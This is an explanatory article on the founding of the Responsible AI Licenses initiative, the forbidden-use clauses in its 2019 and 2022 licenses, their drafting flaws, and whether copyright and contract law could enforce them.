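# The Founding and Early History of the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) Initiative

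## Why did AI researchers start writing licenses, and who were they?

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) is a volunteer initiative that writes software licenses for artificial intelligence. Researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and Northwestern University started it in 2018 and early 2019 with a patent lawyer, Christopher Hines. Its licenses let developers share AI software while forbidding a list of harmful uses, including surveillance and crime prediction. License terms that forbid or permit particular uses are called behavioral-use clauses. The first two licenses came out in early 2019. One was a source code license for developers who copy, modify or redistribute code, and the other was an end-user license for people and firms that use finished software.

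### Licenses and open source

Copyright law gives a program's author the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. Everyone else needs permission, which a license grants, usually on conditions. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020), the founders' fullest statement of their case, lists the parts of a license: a licensor who holds the rights, a licensee who receives the permission, a description of the work, and the restrictions. Commercial software licenses already restricted behavior. Vendors commonly limit a program to a customer's internal use or to certain countries, or forbid the customer to modify it.

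Most published research code comes with much lighter conditions. A permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets anyone copy, change and share the code or build it into a product for sale, and requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Other open source licenses have more requirements, such as the GNU Affero General Public License, under which people who reuse the code must disclose their own source code, according to the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. But none of these licenses restricts what users may do with the running program.

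Open source licenses deliberately leave out restrictions on use. The Open Source Definition, the standard for deciding which licenses count as open source, bars discrimination against persons or groups, so an open source license cannot exclude police forces. It also bars discrimination against fields of endeavor, so the license cannot prohibit surveillance. These rules let a programmer combine dozens of open source packages without checking whether each one permits the intended use. But an author who picks an open source license gives up any say over what people use the code for.

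### The problem with publishing AI code

The founders of RAIL thought AI made that tradeoff unacceptable. The RAIL Initiative's website gives the example of a tool that helps doctors diagnose cancer faster and more accurately but can also serve in a powerful surveillance system. This was the founders' reasoning from the start. Clark (2019) quoted the passage as early as February 25, 2019, in *Import AI 135*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI research.

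The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* gives the technical reason. In older systems, an engineer chose by hand the features a program should look for, which tied the program to one job. Newer "end-to-end" methods learn the features from examples, so replacing the training data changes what the system is for. Contractor and colleagues note that much the same image-recognition design can learn to identify faces, find cancerous regions in a mammogram, or pick out buildings and people from an unmanned vehicle. A researcher who publishes the mammogram code has therefore done much of the work for the other two uses.

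Researchers could not easily avoid the problem by withholding their code, either. NeurIPS and CVPR, two of the largest AI conferences, expected authors to submit code with their papers, and some journals made sharing it promptly a condition of publication. The founders did not dispute that other scientists need the code to verify results, or that people without large budgets need it to build on them. But they were troubled that publishing code meant giving up all control over it, which they described as a moral dilemma that could itself hold back the sharing of research.

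### From guidelines to licenses

Ethical guidelines were the obvious remedy, and by 2020 many already existed. Danish Contractor, one of RAIL's founders, and his colleagues cite a survey of 84 sets of AI guidelines, in which principles such as transparency and fairness appeared in 73 to 86 percent. But compliance was voluntary, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing", or professing concern for ethics while doing little about it. Contractor told VentureBeat at the launch that guidelines were "just fruitless" in the legal world.

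Contractor and colleagues argued that legislation, though enforceable, could not keep pace with the software because legislators need time to deliberate and often lack direct experience of computer science. Their two examples were the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and San Francisco's ban on facial recognition. The ban is a weak example of slow legislation, since San Francisco passed it in May 2019, only three months after the first RAIL licenses came out. However, it applied only to the city's own agencies.

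*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) later gave a better reason for not waiting on legislators. Whether a use is safe often depends on the flaws of one particular model. A translation system that gets many words wrong may be fine for recreation but dangerous for medical or legal documents. A statute based on broad categories of risk cannot easily make that distinction, but the people who built the system know which uses its flaws make unsafe.

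A large company can have its lawyers write terms for each product, and if the software runs on its own servers, it can cut off customers who break those terms. McDuff and colleagues observe that many research teams lack such resources, so they end up either releasing their code with no restrictions or not releasing it at all.

The founders' example of withholding is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019. OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. The company withheld the full model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale.

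A week later VentureBeat reported that the partial release kept outsiders from fully verifying or replicating the results. Critics including François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that it hurt the students and academics with the least access to resources and would do little to stop malicious people from reproducing the model. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said they were not highly confident that the good uses would outweigh the bad, and that OpenAI had considered giving vetted researchers access.

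GPT-2 cannot have prompted RAIL, because the source code license is dated two days before OpenAI's announcement, but the founders used it as a well-known example in their 2020 paper. The case also showed that there were options between releasing a model and withholding it, such as giving everyone a smaller model or giving vetted partners the full one. These options require an organization that can build several versions or screen applicants, which a graduate student with a code repository cannot do.

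The founders chose licenses because they rely on existing law, need no new legislation, and let each developer tailor the limits to a particular system. Contractor and colleagues also valued licenses as a signal to other developers and to governments that the author of a system takes responsibility for it.

Anandkumar's objection also applies to licenses, however. Someone prepared to rebuild a withheld model to spread lies will not be deterred by a license, and Clark made the same point about RAIL within weeks of its launch. The argument for licenses is strongest for lawful businesses with something to lose. The founders described one such case to VentureBeat, in which an insurer uses a fitness-tracking app to raise its customers' premiums. An insurer has a legal department and a reputation to protect. Their other example was a camera filter that somebody converts into a tool for deepfakes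 (fabricated but realistic images or video of real people). That misuse is much harder for a license to prevent, because the culprit may be anonymous and may not care about violating it.

### The Future of Computing Academy

The founders met in the Future of Computing Academy, according to VentureBeat. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major professional organization for computer scientists, set up the Academy in 2017 for the next generation of the profession. Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, told applicants that an elected committee would govern the Academy and that membership was a commitment to serve, not an award. More than 300 people applied for 45 places, according to *Prof. Castrillon*, a notice about one of the successful applicants from cfaed, a research center in Dresden. The Academy first met in San Francisco on June 25, 2017.

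Many of those present agreed that computing researchers had to do more about the harm their inventions caused. After several months of discussion, twelve people signed a proposal, which was posted on the Academy's blog on March 29, 2018. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) later reissued it as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something*. They began by noting that computer scientists habitually sold their work on its benefits to society, in papers, grant applications and press releases, while the news was filling up with lost privacy, false information and threatened jobs. They compared this to a medical literature that reported what treatments cure and ignored the side effects.

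As a remedy, Hecht and colleagues wanted peer reviewers, the researchers who evaluate a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, to insist that authors discuss the likely negative effects of their work as rigorously as the positive ones. A paper on software that generates realistic video, for example, would have to address what such video might do to privacy and democratic debate. The signatories did not ask authors to foresee everything, and suggested as a first threshold that a paper address any relevant harm that had already received significant media coverage.

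They expected critics to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They answered that researchers already make such predictions whenever they claim a future benefit, and that the proposal only asked them to forecast both benefits and harms honestly. They conceded that some authors would paste in boilerplate, but thought even that was better than saying nothing.

The signatories argued that taxpayers should not fund research that is likely to hurt them, and that reviewers should be very critical of grant applications for work that would do more harm than good. They were more lenient about papers. They thought conferences should still publish papers on such work, but that the profession should consider a researcher's choice of projects in decisions about hiring and promotion. They also wanted authors to name policies or further technologies that could reduce the damage.

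In August 2018, Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* called the proposal the highest-profile push of its kind and reported a long, combative argument about it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One commenter objected that engineers are not philosophers.

Hecht and colleagues' proposal relied on peer review, which ends when a paper is published, and did not include licenses. A researcher could fully disclose a system's dangers, publish the paper, and still release the code under an MIT license that let anyone cause the harms the paper described. A behavioral-use clause takes effect when the code is released and binds the people who use it, which peer review cannot do. Both efforts were aimed at researchers. VentureBeat reported that RAIL was focusing first on those who publish papers and source code at conferences such as NeurIPS, AAAI and ICML. In 2020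 Contractor and colleagues combined the two ideas, suggesting that authors could turn the harms they list in an impact statement into license terms.

### The founders

Two of the founders had signed the 2018 proposal. Brent Hecht, the first name on it, was an assistant professor at Northwestern University and co-chair of the Academy. He told VentureBeat that open source had once seemed unquestionably good, but that many people had since recognized how openness can cause harm. Danish Contractor worked at IBM Research in New Delhi. He was a spokesman for RAIL at its launch and later chaired the initiative.

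Julia Haines, a senior user experience researcher at Google in San Francisco, did not sign the proposal. She wanted RAIL to ask experts in the non-computing fields where AI was spreading which misuses worried them.

Daniel McDuff did not sign it either, and his part in the launch is harder to document. In 2019, VentureBeat listed Microsoft among the founders' employers without naming anyone who worked there. That person was probably McDuff, because the 2020 paper lists him as a Microsoft Research employee and a member of the initiative. Hecht also worked at Microsoft Research by 2020, but VentureBeat had described him only as a Northwestern professor.

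Christopher Hines, the patent lawyer, wrote the first two licenses. The 2020 paper lists him at K&L Gates, a large international law firm. He turned the researchers' concerns into a legal instrument, which he described as an attempt to control behavior through intellectual property rights and contract law. He expected several legal challenges. Hecht also expected controversy, and considered the resulting debate one of the project's main benefits.

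Jenny Lee had joined by November 2020, when the founders' paper listed her as an author affiliated with RAIL. She may have been involved earlier. VentureBeat's launch report did not mention her, but it did not mention McDuff either, so the omission is only weak evidence that she joined after the launch.

### When the initiative began

Sources date the start of RAIL to either 2018 or 2019, partly because they refer to different events. McDuff and colleagues write that licenses of this kind were first proposed in 2018. *From RAIL to Open RAIL* and Contractor's article for the OECD, *Responsible AI licenses*, both date the founding of the initiative to 2019. The RAIL Initiative's news page lists the release of the first prototype licenses under January 2019. ScanCode LicenseDB's copy of the source code license, *Responsible AI Source Code License* (2019), has the heading "Version 1.0, February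 12, 2019".

VentureBeat's launch report was probably published between February 12 and February 22, 2019. It refers to that year's AAAI conference, which ended on February 1, as recent. It also describes both licenses as having become available within the previous two weeks, which, together with the date on the source code license, suggests that it ran no earlier than February 12. It almost certainly ran by about February 22, because VentureBeat's piece on GPT-2, from the week after the model's release, already quotes the interview with Contractor.

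According to the same report, the licenses came out of conversations between the researchers and Hines over "the better part of the past year". Counting back from February 2019 puts the start of those conversations in the spring or summer of 2018, around the time of the peer review proposal or shortly after. The idea and the drafting therefore date from 2018, and the public launch from 2019.

The RAIL Initiative's 2024 post *Announcing the RAIL License Generator* dates the introduction of the first licenses to 2018, which contradicts the initiative's own news page and the date on the license. The post probably confuses the start of work on the licenses with their release. The gap between January and February 2019 is easier to explain, since a "prototype" may well have circulated for a few weeks before Hines and the others settled on a version 1.0.

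## What did the first two licenses allow and forbid?

Version 1.0 of the source code license has seven short sections. The first four define its terms, give permission to use the code, list the forbidden uses, and set out what the licensor may do about a violation. The other three disclaim warranties, limit liability, and let people who redistribute the code sell support or a warranty at their own risk. In the copy held by ScanCode LicenseDB, accessing or using the software counts as accepting the license.

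### The copyright grant

Each contributor gives the user a copyright license to copy the code, make derivative works, and distribute the code or those works. The license is worldwide and royalty-free. It is also non-exclusive, so the author can still license the same code to others on different terms. Commercial use is allowed, and people who modify the code do not have to publish their source. A company could sell a product containing the code as long as it avoided the listed uses and included a complete copy of the license.

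The RAIL Initiative's FAQ names Apache 2.0 as the closest existing license. The first two licenses have similar definitions and liability sections, but they differ from Apache 2.0 in more than their restrictions on use.

| | Apache 2.0 | RAIL source code license 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright permission | Copy, modify, distribute, sublicense, publicly display and perform | Copy, modify, distribute |
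| Revocation | Copyright grant is irrevocable | Licensor may terminate after a restricted use |
| Patents | Contributors license patents that their contributions would infringe | No patent license |
| Duties on redistribution | Include the license, keep existing notices, mark changed files | Include the license |
| Limits on use | None | Four restricted areas |

The lack of a patent license is surprising because Hines, who drafted the text, was a patent lawyer. Without one, it is unclear whether an author who has patented a method can charge people for running the code that implements it.

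The definitions also differ. Under Apache 2.0, a "contribution" is something a person deliberately submits to the project. The RAIL definition covers any derivative work, and a "contributor" is anyone who provides one. Read literally, this definition makes a company that sells a modified version a contributor and gives its customers the right to copy and modify the product. The founders probably did not intend this, because it would put off companies that like Apache 2.0 for letting them keep their own additions proprietary.

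### The four restricted areas

The surveillance clauses forbid using the software to detect or infer a person's membership of any class protected by US federal law, or any feature of their identity. The listed features include name, race, religion, health, employment history and location "at any geographical level".

Both clauses apply regardless of the purpose of the inference or the person's consent, and neither mentions watching anyone. They therefore cover many uses that few people would call surveillance. VentureBeat's *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI* pointed out that the same facial recognition software can identify missing children or track down political dissidents. The license forbids both uses because both involve identifying someone. It also seems to forbid a program that finds names in court records to black them out. *Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL)*,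 a guide from the software company Mend, objects that the clause rules out many socially useful applications. But an employer could probably use licensed software to measure how fast warehouse workers pack boxes, because packing speed is not obviously a feature of anyone's identity.

The restriction on computer-generated media is much narrower. It forbids making or altering realistic audio, photographs or video of people and events without a caption, watermark or metadata file that discloses the software's role. It does not cover written text, so it would not have restricted the mass-produced deceptive writing that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 two days later.

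Five of the six health care clauses are about insurance, and they apply to car insurers as well as health insurers. Nobody may use the software to predict whether a person will file a claim, to determine a premium, or to deny an application or a claim. The sixth clause forbids diagnosing a medical condition "without human oversight", but the license does not define oversight, which could mean a doctor examining every patient or a technician checking a sample of results once a month.

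The crime section has eight clauses. The first two forbid predicting the likelihood that any person will commit a crime, has committed one or is a criminal. They cover the risk scores that some courts use in decisions about bail and sentencing. They also cover a bank's estimate of whether a customer is committing fraud, and even a defense lawyer's use of the software to argue that a client is probably innocent.

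It is less clear whether the section covers software that forecasts burglaries by neighborhood, a common form of predictive policing. The answer depends on the phrase "a crime will be committed by any person". The forecast is allowed if "any person" means a particular individual, because it doesn't identify one, but forbidden if it means anyone at all, because every burglary is committed by someone.

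The remaining six crime clauses mostly repeat the first two for particular kinds of evidence, such as facial features, heart rate, brain imaging and social media data, and two of the insurance clauses likewise repeat broader ones. The founders may have wanted to leave no doubt that the licenses covered the practices that especially worried them. But courts often presume that every clause in a contract has some effect of its own, so a violator could argue that the general clauses must be narrower than they look.

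The license allows everything outside the four areas. It has no clause on weapons, so software that picks out buildings for a drone to bomb would not break its terms. *Responsible AI Licences*, a short note from the law firm Slaughter and May, lists military operations among the harmful uses of AI that have become a real possibility. The license also doesn't restrict software for hiring or lending, unless the software infers a protected trait. The RAIL Initiative called the list of restrictions a starting point and said it was developing a formal process for adding more.

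### Four separate licenses and a combined one

The FAQ also refers to four separate licenses, one each for health care, justice, media and surveillance, and to a combined license. Version 1.0 contains all four sets of restrictions, so it is presumably the combined one. The separate licenses let developers choose the areas that worried them. The developer of a voice synthesizer, for example, could require labels on synthetic speech without taking a position on insurance. A developer who wanted restrictions in two areas could attach two licenses, and users would have to accept both before using or installing the software.

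The initiative discouraged developers from writing their own restrictions and invited them to send in suggestions instead, arguing that only legal experts could make the clauses robust. Developers could therefore tailor the first licenses mainly by choosing among the four areas. By 2020 the founders were arguing for limits tailored to each system.

### How the wording applies to four cases

The readings below follow the words of the license, and a court might interpret them differently.

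One of the founders' examples of a violation was an insurer setting premiums from fitness data, which the license text clearly covers. The insurer would break both the general ban on determining premiums and a narrower clause on data about a person's lifestyle. Giving only discounts to active customers would still break both, because the ban covers any premium, not just increases. The insurer could still use the software to approve claims faster, since the license forbids only denying them.

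The license allows a realistic fake video if a caption discloses that the software generated it. This applies even to a video of a politician confessing to an invented crime, because the clause has no test for deception or harm. Disclosure in a metadata file would also be enough, though most viewers would never open it. Someone else who later crops out the caption with an ordinary video editor has not broken the license, because they have not used the licensed software.

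Contractor and colleagues later drafted a clause that would handle the fake confession video better. The sample license in the 2022 version of their paper forbids imitating a person's likeness or voice to damage their reputation. That covers the video with or without a caption, but the licensor would have to prove that its maker intended the damage.

Suppose an app estimates a user's age so that it can enlarge its text for older people. The surveillance section allows this under an exception for inferring age and medical conditions solely to improve the accessibility of software or hardware. The app should not store the result without the licensor's explicit, time-limited permission, so the developer would have to ask for that permission or have the app estimate the user's age again each time. The exception does not cover a website that estimates age to keep children out, because that does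 not improve accessibility.

The exception is also attached only to the clause on features of identity, not to the separate ban on inferring legally protected classes. US federal law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination and protects people with disabilities, so the ban, taken literally, could forbid what the exception allows. A sensible reader would apply the exception to both clauses, since it would otherwise achieve very little.

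The health care section forbids diagnosis only when there is no human oversight, which implies that a diagnostic tool supervised by a doctor is acceptable. But the surveillance section forbids inferring a person's medical conditions for any purpose except accessibility, and diagnosis is such an inference. On a literal reading, the license forbids faster and more accurate cancer diagnosis, which is the initiative's own example of a use worth protecting.

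The two clauses can reasonably be reconciled. The ban on inferring medical conditions is under the heading "Surveillance" and concerns features of a person's identity, and a tumor on an anonymous scan is arguably not one. The clause on diagnosis would also have little point if the ban already covered nearly all diagnosis. Still, a hospital's lawyers might well prefer software whose license did not need this defense. A developer who adopted only the separate health care license would presumably avoid the problem, since the ban is among the surveillance restrictions. The contradiction may have come from joining lists that Hines and the others had written to stand alone.

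### What the licensor could do about a violation

If a user puts the software to a restricted use, the licensor may terminate the license and disable the software, using instructions installed in advance or afterwards. The licensor may also take possession of all copies without notice, or require the user to return or destroy them and certify the destruction in writing. It may post a notice on its website for a year, "release/delete" all data collected through the software, and notify everyone affected. It can still go to court.

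Several of these remedies suit a vendor of finished software better than a researcher with a public code repository. A remote off switch does not work well in source code, because anyone who can read the code can find and remove it. Taking possession of copies "wherever located" makes sense for leased equipment but not for files that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

The right over data could itself cause harm. The clause does not specify who has to release the data, or to whom. "Release" probably means that the user must give the data up, but if it means "publish", a licensor could respond to a misuse of medical records by making them public.

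Version 1.0 also gives violators no chance to correct a mistake. Contractor and colleagues observe that a simple notice may be enough to fix an inadvertent breach, and they advise licensors to plan how each type of breach can be cured, but the sample license in their paper has no such provision either. Termination also does not clearly depend on who was at fault. "The occurrence" of a restricted use triggers it, so a licensor could try to terminate a careful user's license because of something a stranger did.

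The most obvious drafting error is in the clause on the website notice, which is supposed to announce that the license "was violated by the Licensor". This names the wronged author as the violator. The drafter must have meant the licensee, whom the license calls only "You". Two smaller errors are that the license defines itself as sections one through eight but has only seven, and that one crime clause mentions an "other User" who is not in the definitions. Slaughter and May called the two licenses basic templates, which seems fair.

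### Whom the restrictions bound

"You" means any person or organization that exercises the permissions in the license. That party promises that neither it nor "any third party subject to Your control" will put the software to a restricted use. A company is therefore responsible for a subsidiary it controls, but usually not for its customers.

Customers who receive the code get a copy of the license with it, and they accept the license by using the software. Contractor and colleagues used the same wording in their sample license and wrote that it ensured that later users would keep the restrictions, much as version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL) keeps redistributed code open. But the GPL requires people who distribute a modified program to license all of it under the GPL. Version 1.0 of the RAIL license requires them only to include a copy of the license, and it does not forbid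 them to add their own contract with different terms.

Online services expose a larger gap. Suppose a fitness company runs the code on its own servers and sells activity scores to an insurer, which uses them to set premiums. The company distributes no software, so it does not have to pass on the license. The insurer never receives the code, and the company does not control the insurer. The licensor would have to argue that the company's use of the software "determined" the premiums, even though the insurer did the final calculation.

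### The end-user license

Several software sites have copied the source code license, but the full text of the end-user license is much harder to find, so its exact terms are uncertain. The initiative's pages do explain its purpose. RAIL recommends adding it to a product's existing end-user agreement, though a developer can also use it alone. It would not need to permit copying or modification, because most customers only run the program.

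The end-user license and the source code license probably forbade the same uses, or nearly the same. According to Mend's guide, they repeat each other's restrictions. However, the guide is not fully reliable on the details, because it treats the two as parts of one license called RAIL-A. RAIL uses that name, which comes from its 2022 naming scheme, only for the end-user license.

The two licenses also differed in how developers attached them. An end-user agreement can appear once, when the customer installs the program. For the source code license, the initiative recommended a reference in every file and preferably at every function, class and data structure. According to the FAQ, the license relies on copyright law, and the way courts have treated software makes a notice on each block important. Programmers also often copy a single function out of a larger project, and a notice on that function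 would be copied with it.

If both licenses were used in the fitness example, the app's developer would accept the source code license, and an insurer that used the finished app would accept the end-user license. But version 1.0 of the source code license did not require the developer to attach an end-user license to the app.

### Version 1.1

The initiative addressed this in version 1.1 of the source code license, dated November 20, 2022. A new clause requires anyone who passes on the software to include the restrictions as an enforceable provision in any legal agreement governing its use or distribution. They must also notify later users of the restrictions and require them to comply. Because the clause covers agreements about use as well as distribution, it can apply to customers of an online service who never receive the code. It might still not apply to the insurer that buys only activity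 scores, since the insurer is not clearly a user of the software.

The change made the license fit the initiative's own definition. In August 2022, the RAIL Initiative had defined a RAIL license as one that includes restrictions on behavior and requires downstream use and redistribution to carry at least the same restrictions. Version 1.0 clearly had the restrictions, but its requirement to include a copy of the license was a weak way of passing them on.

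The new clause refers to "the Work", a term the license does not define, while the rest of the text uses "Contribution". The drafters may have taken the sentence from another license without adapting it. They left the four lists of restrictions unchanged, including the conflict over medical diagnosis, and did not correct the count of eight sections or the notice that assigns blame to the licensor.

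Developers who reused the text also copied its mistakes. Rust Digger, a site about packages for the Rust programming language, hosts one adaptation that replaces the four lists with the developer's own terms of use. It extends the website notice from one year to ten, but the notice still names the licensor as the violator.

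## Could the restrictions be enforced, and were the licenses open source?

Suppose an insurer uses RAIL-licensed code to set premiums and ignores complaints from the code's author. According to Contractor and colleagues, the author could sue for breach of contract or for infringement of intellectual property rights, usually copyright.

Breach of contract and copyright infringement have very different remedies. Contract damages generally cover only the loss the breach caused, and an author who gave the code away has lost no fee. A copyright owner can claim the infringer's profits or up to $150,000 per work, and can also seek an injunction, the seizure of infringing copies and legal costs. A contract also generally binds only the people who made it, while copyright applies to everyone. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, set out these differences in *MDY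 Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010).

An author's claim against a user who breaks a license depends on whether the broken term is a condition or a covenant. A condition limits the permission to copy, so a user who copies the work in breach of one does so without permission, and the author can bring the stronger claim, copyright infringement. A covenant is a promise that accompanies the permission. A user who breaks one still has permission to copy, so the author can sue only for breach of contract.

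### Two rulings on license terms

Robert Jacobsen managed an open source project whose software, DecoderPro, lets hobbyists program the chips in model trains. He accused Matthew Katzer's company of copying DecoderPro files into a competing product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes, all of which the project's license required. The trial court thought this was at most a breach of contract and refused a preliminary injunction.

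The Federal Circuit rejected that view on appeal in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). The license gave permission to modify and distribute the files "provided that" users followed its terms, and under California contract law those words typically create a condition. Katzer also argued that an author who charges nothing has no economic interest to protect. The court disagreed because the required notices led new users and contributors back to the project. It added that such terms might be meaningless without injunctions, because nobody could reliably put a price on the harm.

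*Jacobsen* helps RAIL because it confirms that copyright law can protect the terms of a free license. But the terms in that case covered modifying and distributing code, which copyright law reserves to the author, while the Ninth Circuit's case was about how people used a program.

Blizzard runs the online game World of Warcraft. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the game's early levels automatically. Blizzard's terms of use included the words "You agree that you will not", followed by a ban on such programs. Blizzard argued that players who used Glider infringed its copyright and that MDY was liable for helping them.

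The Ninth Circuit held that the ban was a covenant. Nothing in Blizzard's terms made permission to play depend on obeying it, and the heading "Limitations on Your Use of the Service" did not change that. Under Delaware law, which governed the terms, courts read ambiguous provisions as covenants where they can, because someone who breaks a condition can lose all their rights under a contract.

The court's second, broader reason was that violating even a condition supports a copyright claim only if the violation involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. The court borrowed an earlier case's example of a license that lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. Reading those pages would break the contract but would not infringe copyright.

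A computer copies a program into memory every time it runs, so Blizzard could point to an act of copying. The court found this link insufficient. If it had accepted the link, any software company could have turned any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement by forbidding it in the license.

### Applying them to RAIL

The restrictions in the RAIL source code license begin "You agree that the Contribution" and then list what users will not do with it. Blizzard's wording was very similar, so a court that followed *MDY* would probably treat the restrictions as covenants. The author could reply that the grant of rights is "Subject to this License", as the founders' sample license puts it, so permission depends on every term. That argument is reasonable, but it has to overcome courts' preference for covenants.

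Changing "You agree" to "provided that" would solve only part of the problem. Inferring a stranger's religion or denying an insurance claim does not copy, modify or distribute the code in any sense the Ninth Circuit would accept. The licensor would have a stronger case if the user had also modified the code, as in the example of the camera filter converted into a deepfake tool. But the license would then have to withhold permission to make the modification, and version 1.0 restricts only what people do with the modified program.

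The duty to include the license with every copy is much closer to the terms in *Jacobsen*, because it governs distribution. An author might therefore have a better copyright claim against a harmless company that distributes copies without the license than against a surveillance company that never shares the code.

Under the termination clause, the author could also end the license after a restricted use and sue for copyright infringement over any later copying or distribution. It is less certain that the author could stop someone from merely running the program. In the Ninth Circuit, people who own their copy of a program may load it into memory without a license. The court treats a user as a licensee instead of an owner if the copyright holder specifies that the user is a licensee, significantly restricts transfer of the software, and imposes notable restrictions on use. RAIL lets anyone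 pass the code on, so a user could plausibly claim to own their copy.

A contract claim avoids these difficulties but may be worth little. In *Jacobsen*, both sides admitted that contract damages might be impossible to calculate. The customers the insurer overcharged would have measurable losses, but they have no contract with the author. A court could still order the insurer to stop. However, the trial court in *Jacobsen* saw the claim as a contract claim and so refused to presume irreparable harm, a presumption that would have made an injunction easier to get.

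Both rulings are older than RAIL and concern ordinary software, so they apply to its licenses only by analogy. They suggest that the founders were right to call behavioral-use clauses legally enforceable, but that enforcing them could have little practical value.

### Detecting a violation

Even an author with a good claim cannot act on it without knowing about the violation. Contractor and colleagues advise licensors to consider how they would detect a violation, what its consequences might be, and what means they have to enforce the license.

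They note that an unlicensed photo on a website is much easier to detect than unlicensed use of spelling-correction software. For hard cases, they suggest requiring annual audits or periodic reports. Neither version 1.0 nor the sample license in their paper has such a requirement, and it would be awkward to apply one to code that anyone can download anonymously.

The consequences matter because a notice can end a careless breach, but nothing can retrieve confidential source code that someone has posted online.

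A company that provides software as an online service can enforce its license by cutting off users who violate it. Blizzard used a detection program called Warden to scan players' computers, and in September 2005 it banned most Glider users. MDY then modified Glider to avoid detection, and Blizzard continued to spend $940,000 a year dealing with complaints about automated play. A researcher who publishes code has no comparable way to detect violations and no accounts to ban.

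The founders' best answer is that many companies would enforce the restrictions on themselves. Corporate lawyers already check the licenses of the software their companies use, including open source software, and would rather avoid a forbidden use than risk expensive litigation. This could work even if the software's author never detected a violation. But lawyers must be able to apply the terms, and some license terms are too vague.

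### From "Good, not Evil" to weather forecasts

The standard example of a vague restriction is the JSON license, which adds one sentence to the MIT license: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor and colleagues object that most users can convince themselves they aren't doing evil. In a blog post, mjg59 (2019) pointed out that it is hard to tell whether the license achieved its aims, because "Good" and "Evil" have no clear meaning.

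The founders instead started from documents that were already more specific, including the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI. They took statements about what AI systems must not do and rewrote them as promises by the licensee. Sometimes they narrowed a principle. For example, the declaration opposes imitating a person to damage their reputation or manipulate others, but the resulting clause covers only damage to reputation.

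They also used AI FactSheets, in which developers describe how they tested a system and where it performs badly. They took five examples from IBM and turned each model's weaknesses into clauses limiting its use. The table compares four of these clauses with one from the Montreal Declaration.

| Starting point | Proposed clause | What the licensor would need to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Weather model trained on data from the northeastern US | No forecasts for other regions | Which place the forecast was for |
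| Object detector that performs badly in poor light | No use in law enforcement, security or surveillance | What kind of work the software was doing |
| Caption generator that guesses at unfamiliar objects | No visual identification for visually impaired people | Whom the software was serving |
| Sentiment classifier that misses sarcasm | Human intermediaries for informal speech and unfiltered social media | Whether a person took part |
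| Principle against spreading false information | No enabling of "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda" | That the information was untrustworthy or was propaganda, and that the software enabled its distribution |

The weather clause is the easiest to check. If a company publishes a forecast for Miami and the author can show that it came from the model, there is little to dispute. But the clause is broader than its purpose. The founders were most worried about storm alerts and navigation, where a bad forecast could kill someone, but the clause also forbids routine rain forecasts for Ohio. It would even forbid retraining the model on Ohio data and then using it there.

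The clause on "lies or propaganda" has much the same defect as "Good, not Evil". Governments and campaigners seldom describe their own messages as propaganda, and a court would be reluctant to decide which side of a political dispute was untrustworthy. The clause also requires licensees to take countermeasures if they discover they are spreading such material unintentionally, which gives them a reason not to check. The founders presented all these clauses as illustrations they did not necessarily endorse, but they included this one in their sample license.

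### Moran's assessment

Christopher Moran, an open source developer, judged RAIL's drafting favorably in The Gradient's *Machine Learning, Ethics, and Open Source Licensing (Part II/II)* (2021). He thought broad ethical licenses fell into a "Good, Not Evil" trap, in which well-meaning users cannot tell whether they comply and courts may find the terms too vague to enforce. His example was the Do No Harm License, which excludes organizations that earn most of their income from activities supporting warfare or nuclear energy. It would deny malware detection software to nuclear reactor operators, who should have the best available.

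RAIL's prohibitions, by contrast, gave users "a checklist" instead of a philosophical question. Moran expected this to make licenses easier to follow and to defend in court, a test he said was still to come. He was right that a list of acts is better than a general appeal to goodness. But the prohibition he quoted as an example forbids inferring any class or aspect of a person that US federal law protects, so users must know that law to tell whether they comply.

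Moran mainly criticized RAIL for having no terms for software running on remote servers, which is how most commercial machine learning works. Version 1.1 later reduced this gap, which the example of the fitness company and the insurer illustrates.

Remote servers also make violations harder to detect. Moran described police departments that avoided local bans on facial recognition by using results from other agencies without asking how those agencies had obtained them. He suggested that licenses require prominent disclosure when a result comes from machine learning, so that people would at least know there was a system to ask about.

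He also noted that a trained model does not automatically fall under the license of the code that trained it, just as an artist who makes a picture with free software can license the picture however they like. This seriously limits a source code license. A company could train a face recognition model with RAIL code and sell only the model's weights, which the buyer could use without receiving any of the licensed code. The buyer would not have agreed to the license's restrictions, even if the company had violated them during training and testing.

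### Who would sue?

Even with clear terms and good evidence, a developer would still have to pay for a lawsuit. Contractor and colleagues acknowledged that an independent developer with a public code repository would struggle to enforce a license against a large corporation. They also warned that unenforced licenses could make ethics washing worse, since developers would appear to have dealt with a danger when they had not. They argued that open source licenses are also hard to enforce. That is true, but a missing copyright notice is usually easier to prove than a secret use.

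They proposed a collective remedy in which developers could publish a list of violations, with dates and the companies' responses, and pro bono lawyers could take up the most serious cases or combine several complaints against the same company. They admitted that public shaming might have little effect by itself, and that enforcement would mean extra work for developers, who were often volunteers.

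Other projects tried to settle disputes outside the courts. The Hippocratic License, as Moran describes it, requires binding arbitration of alleged human rights abuses. Users who refuse to take part, or who lose, forfeit their license after three months. The developers of ml5.js, a machine learning library, proposed a committee to judge violations of a code of conduct. The committee could handle unforeseen cases, but the developers acknowledged that hostile users might try to gain influence over it.

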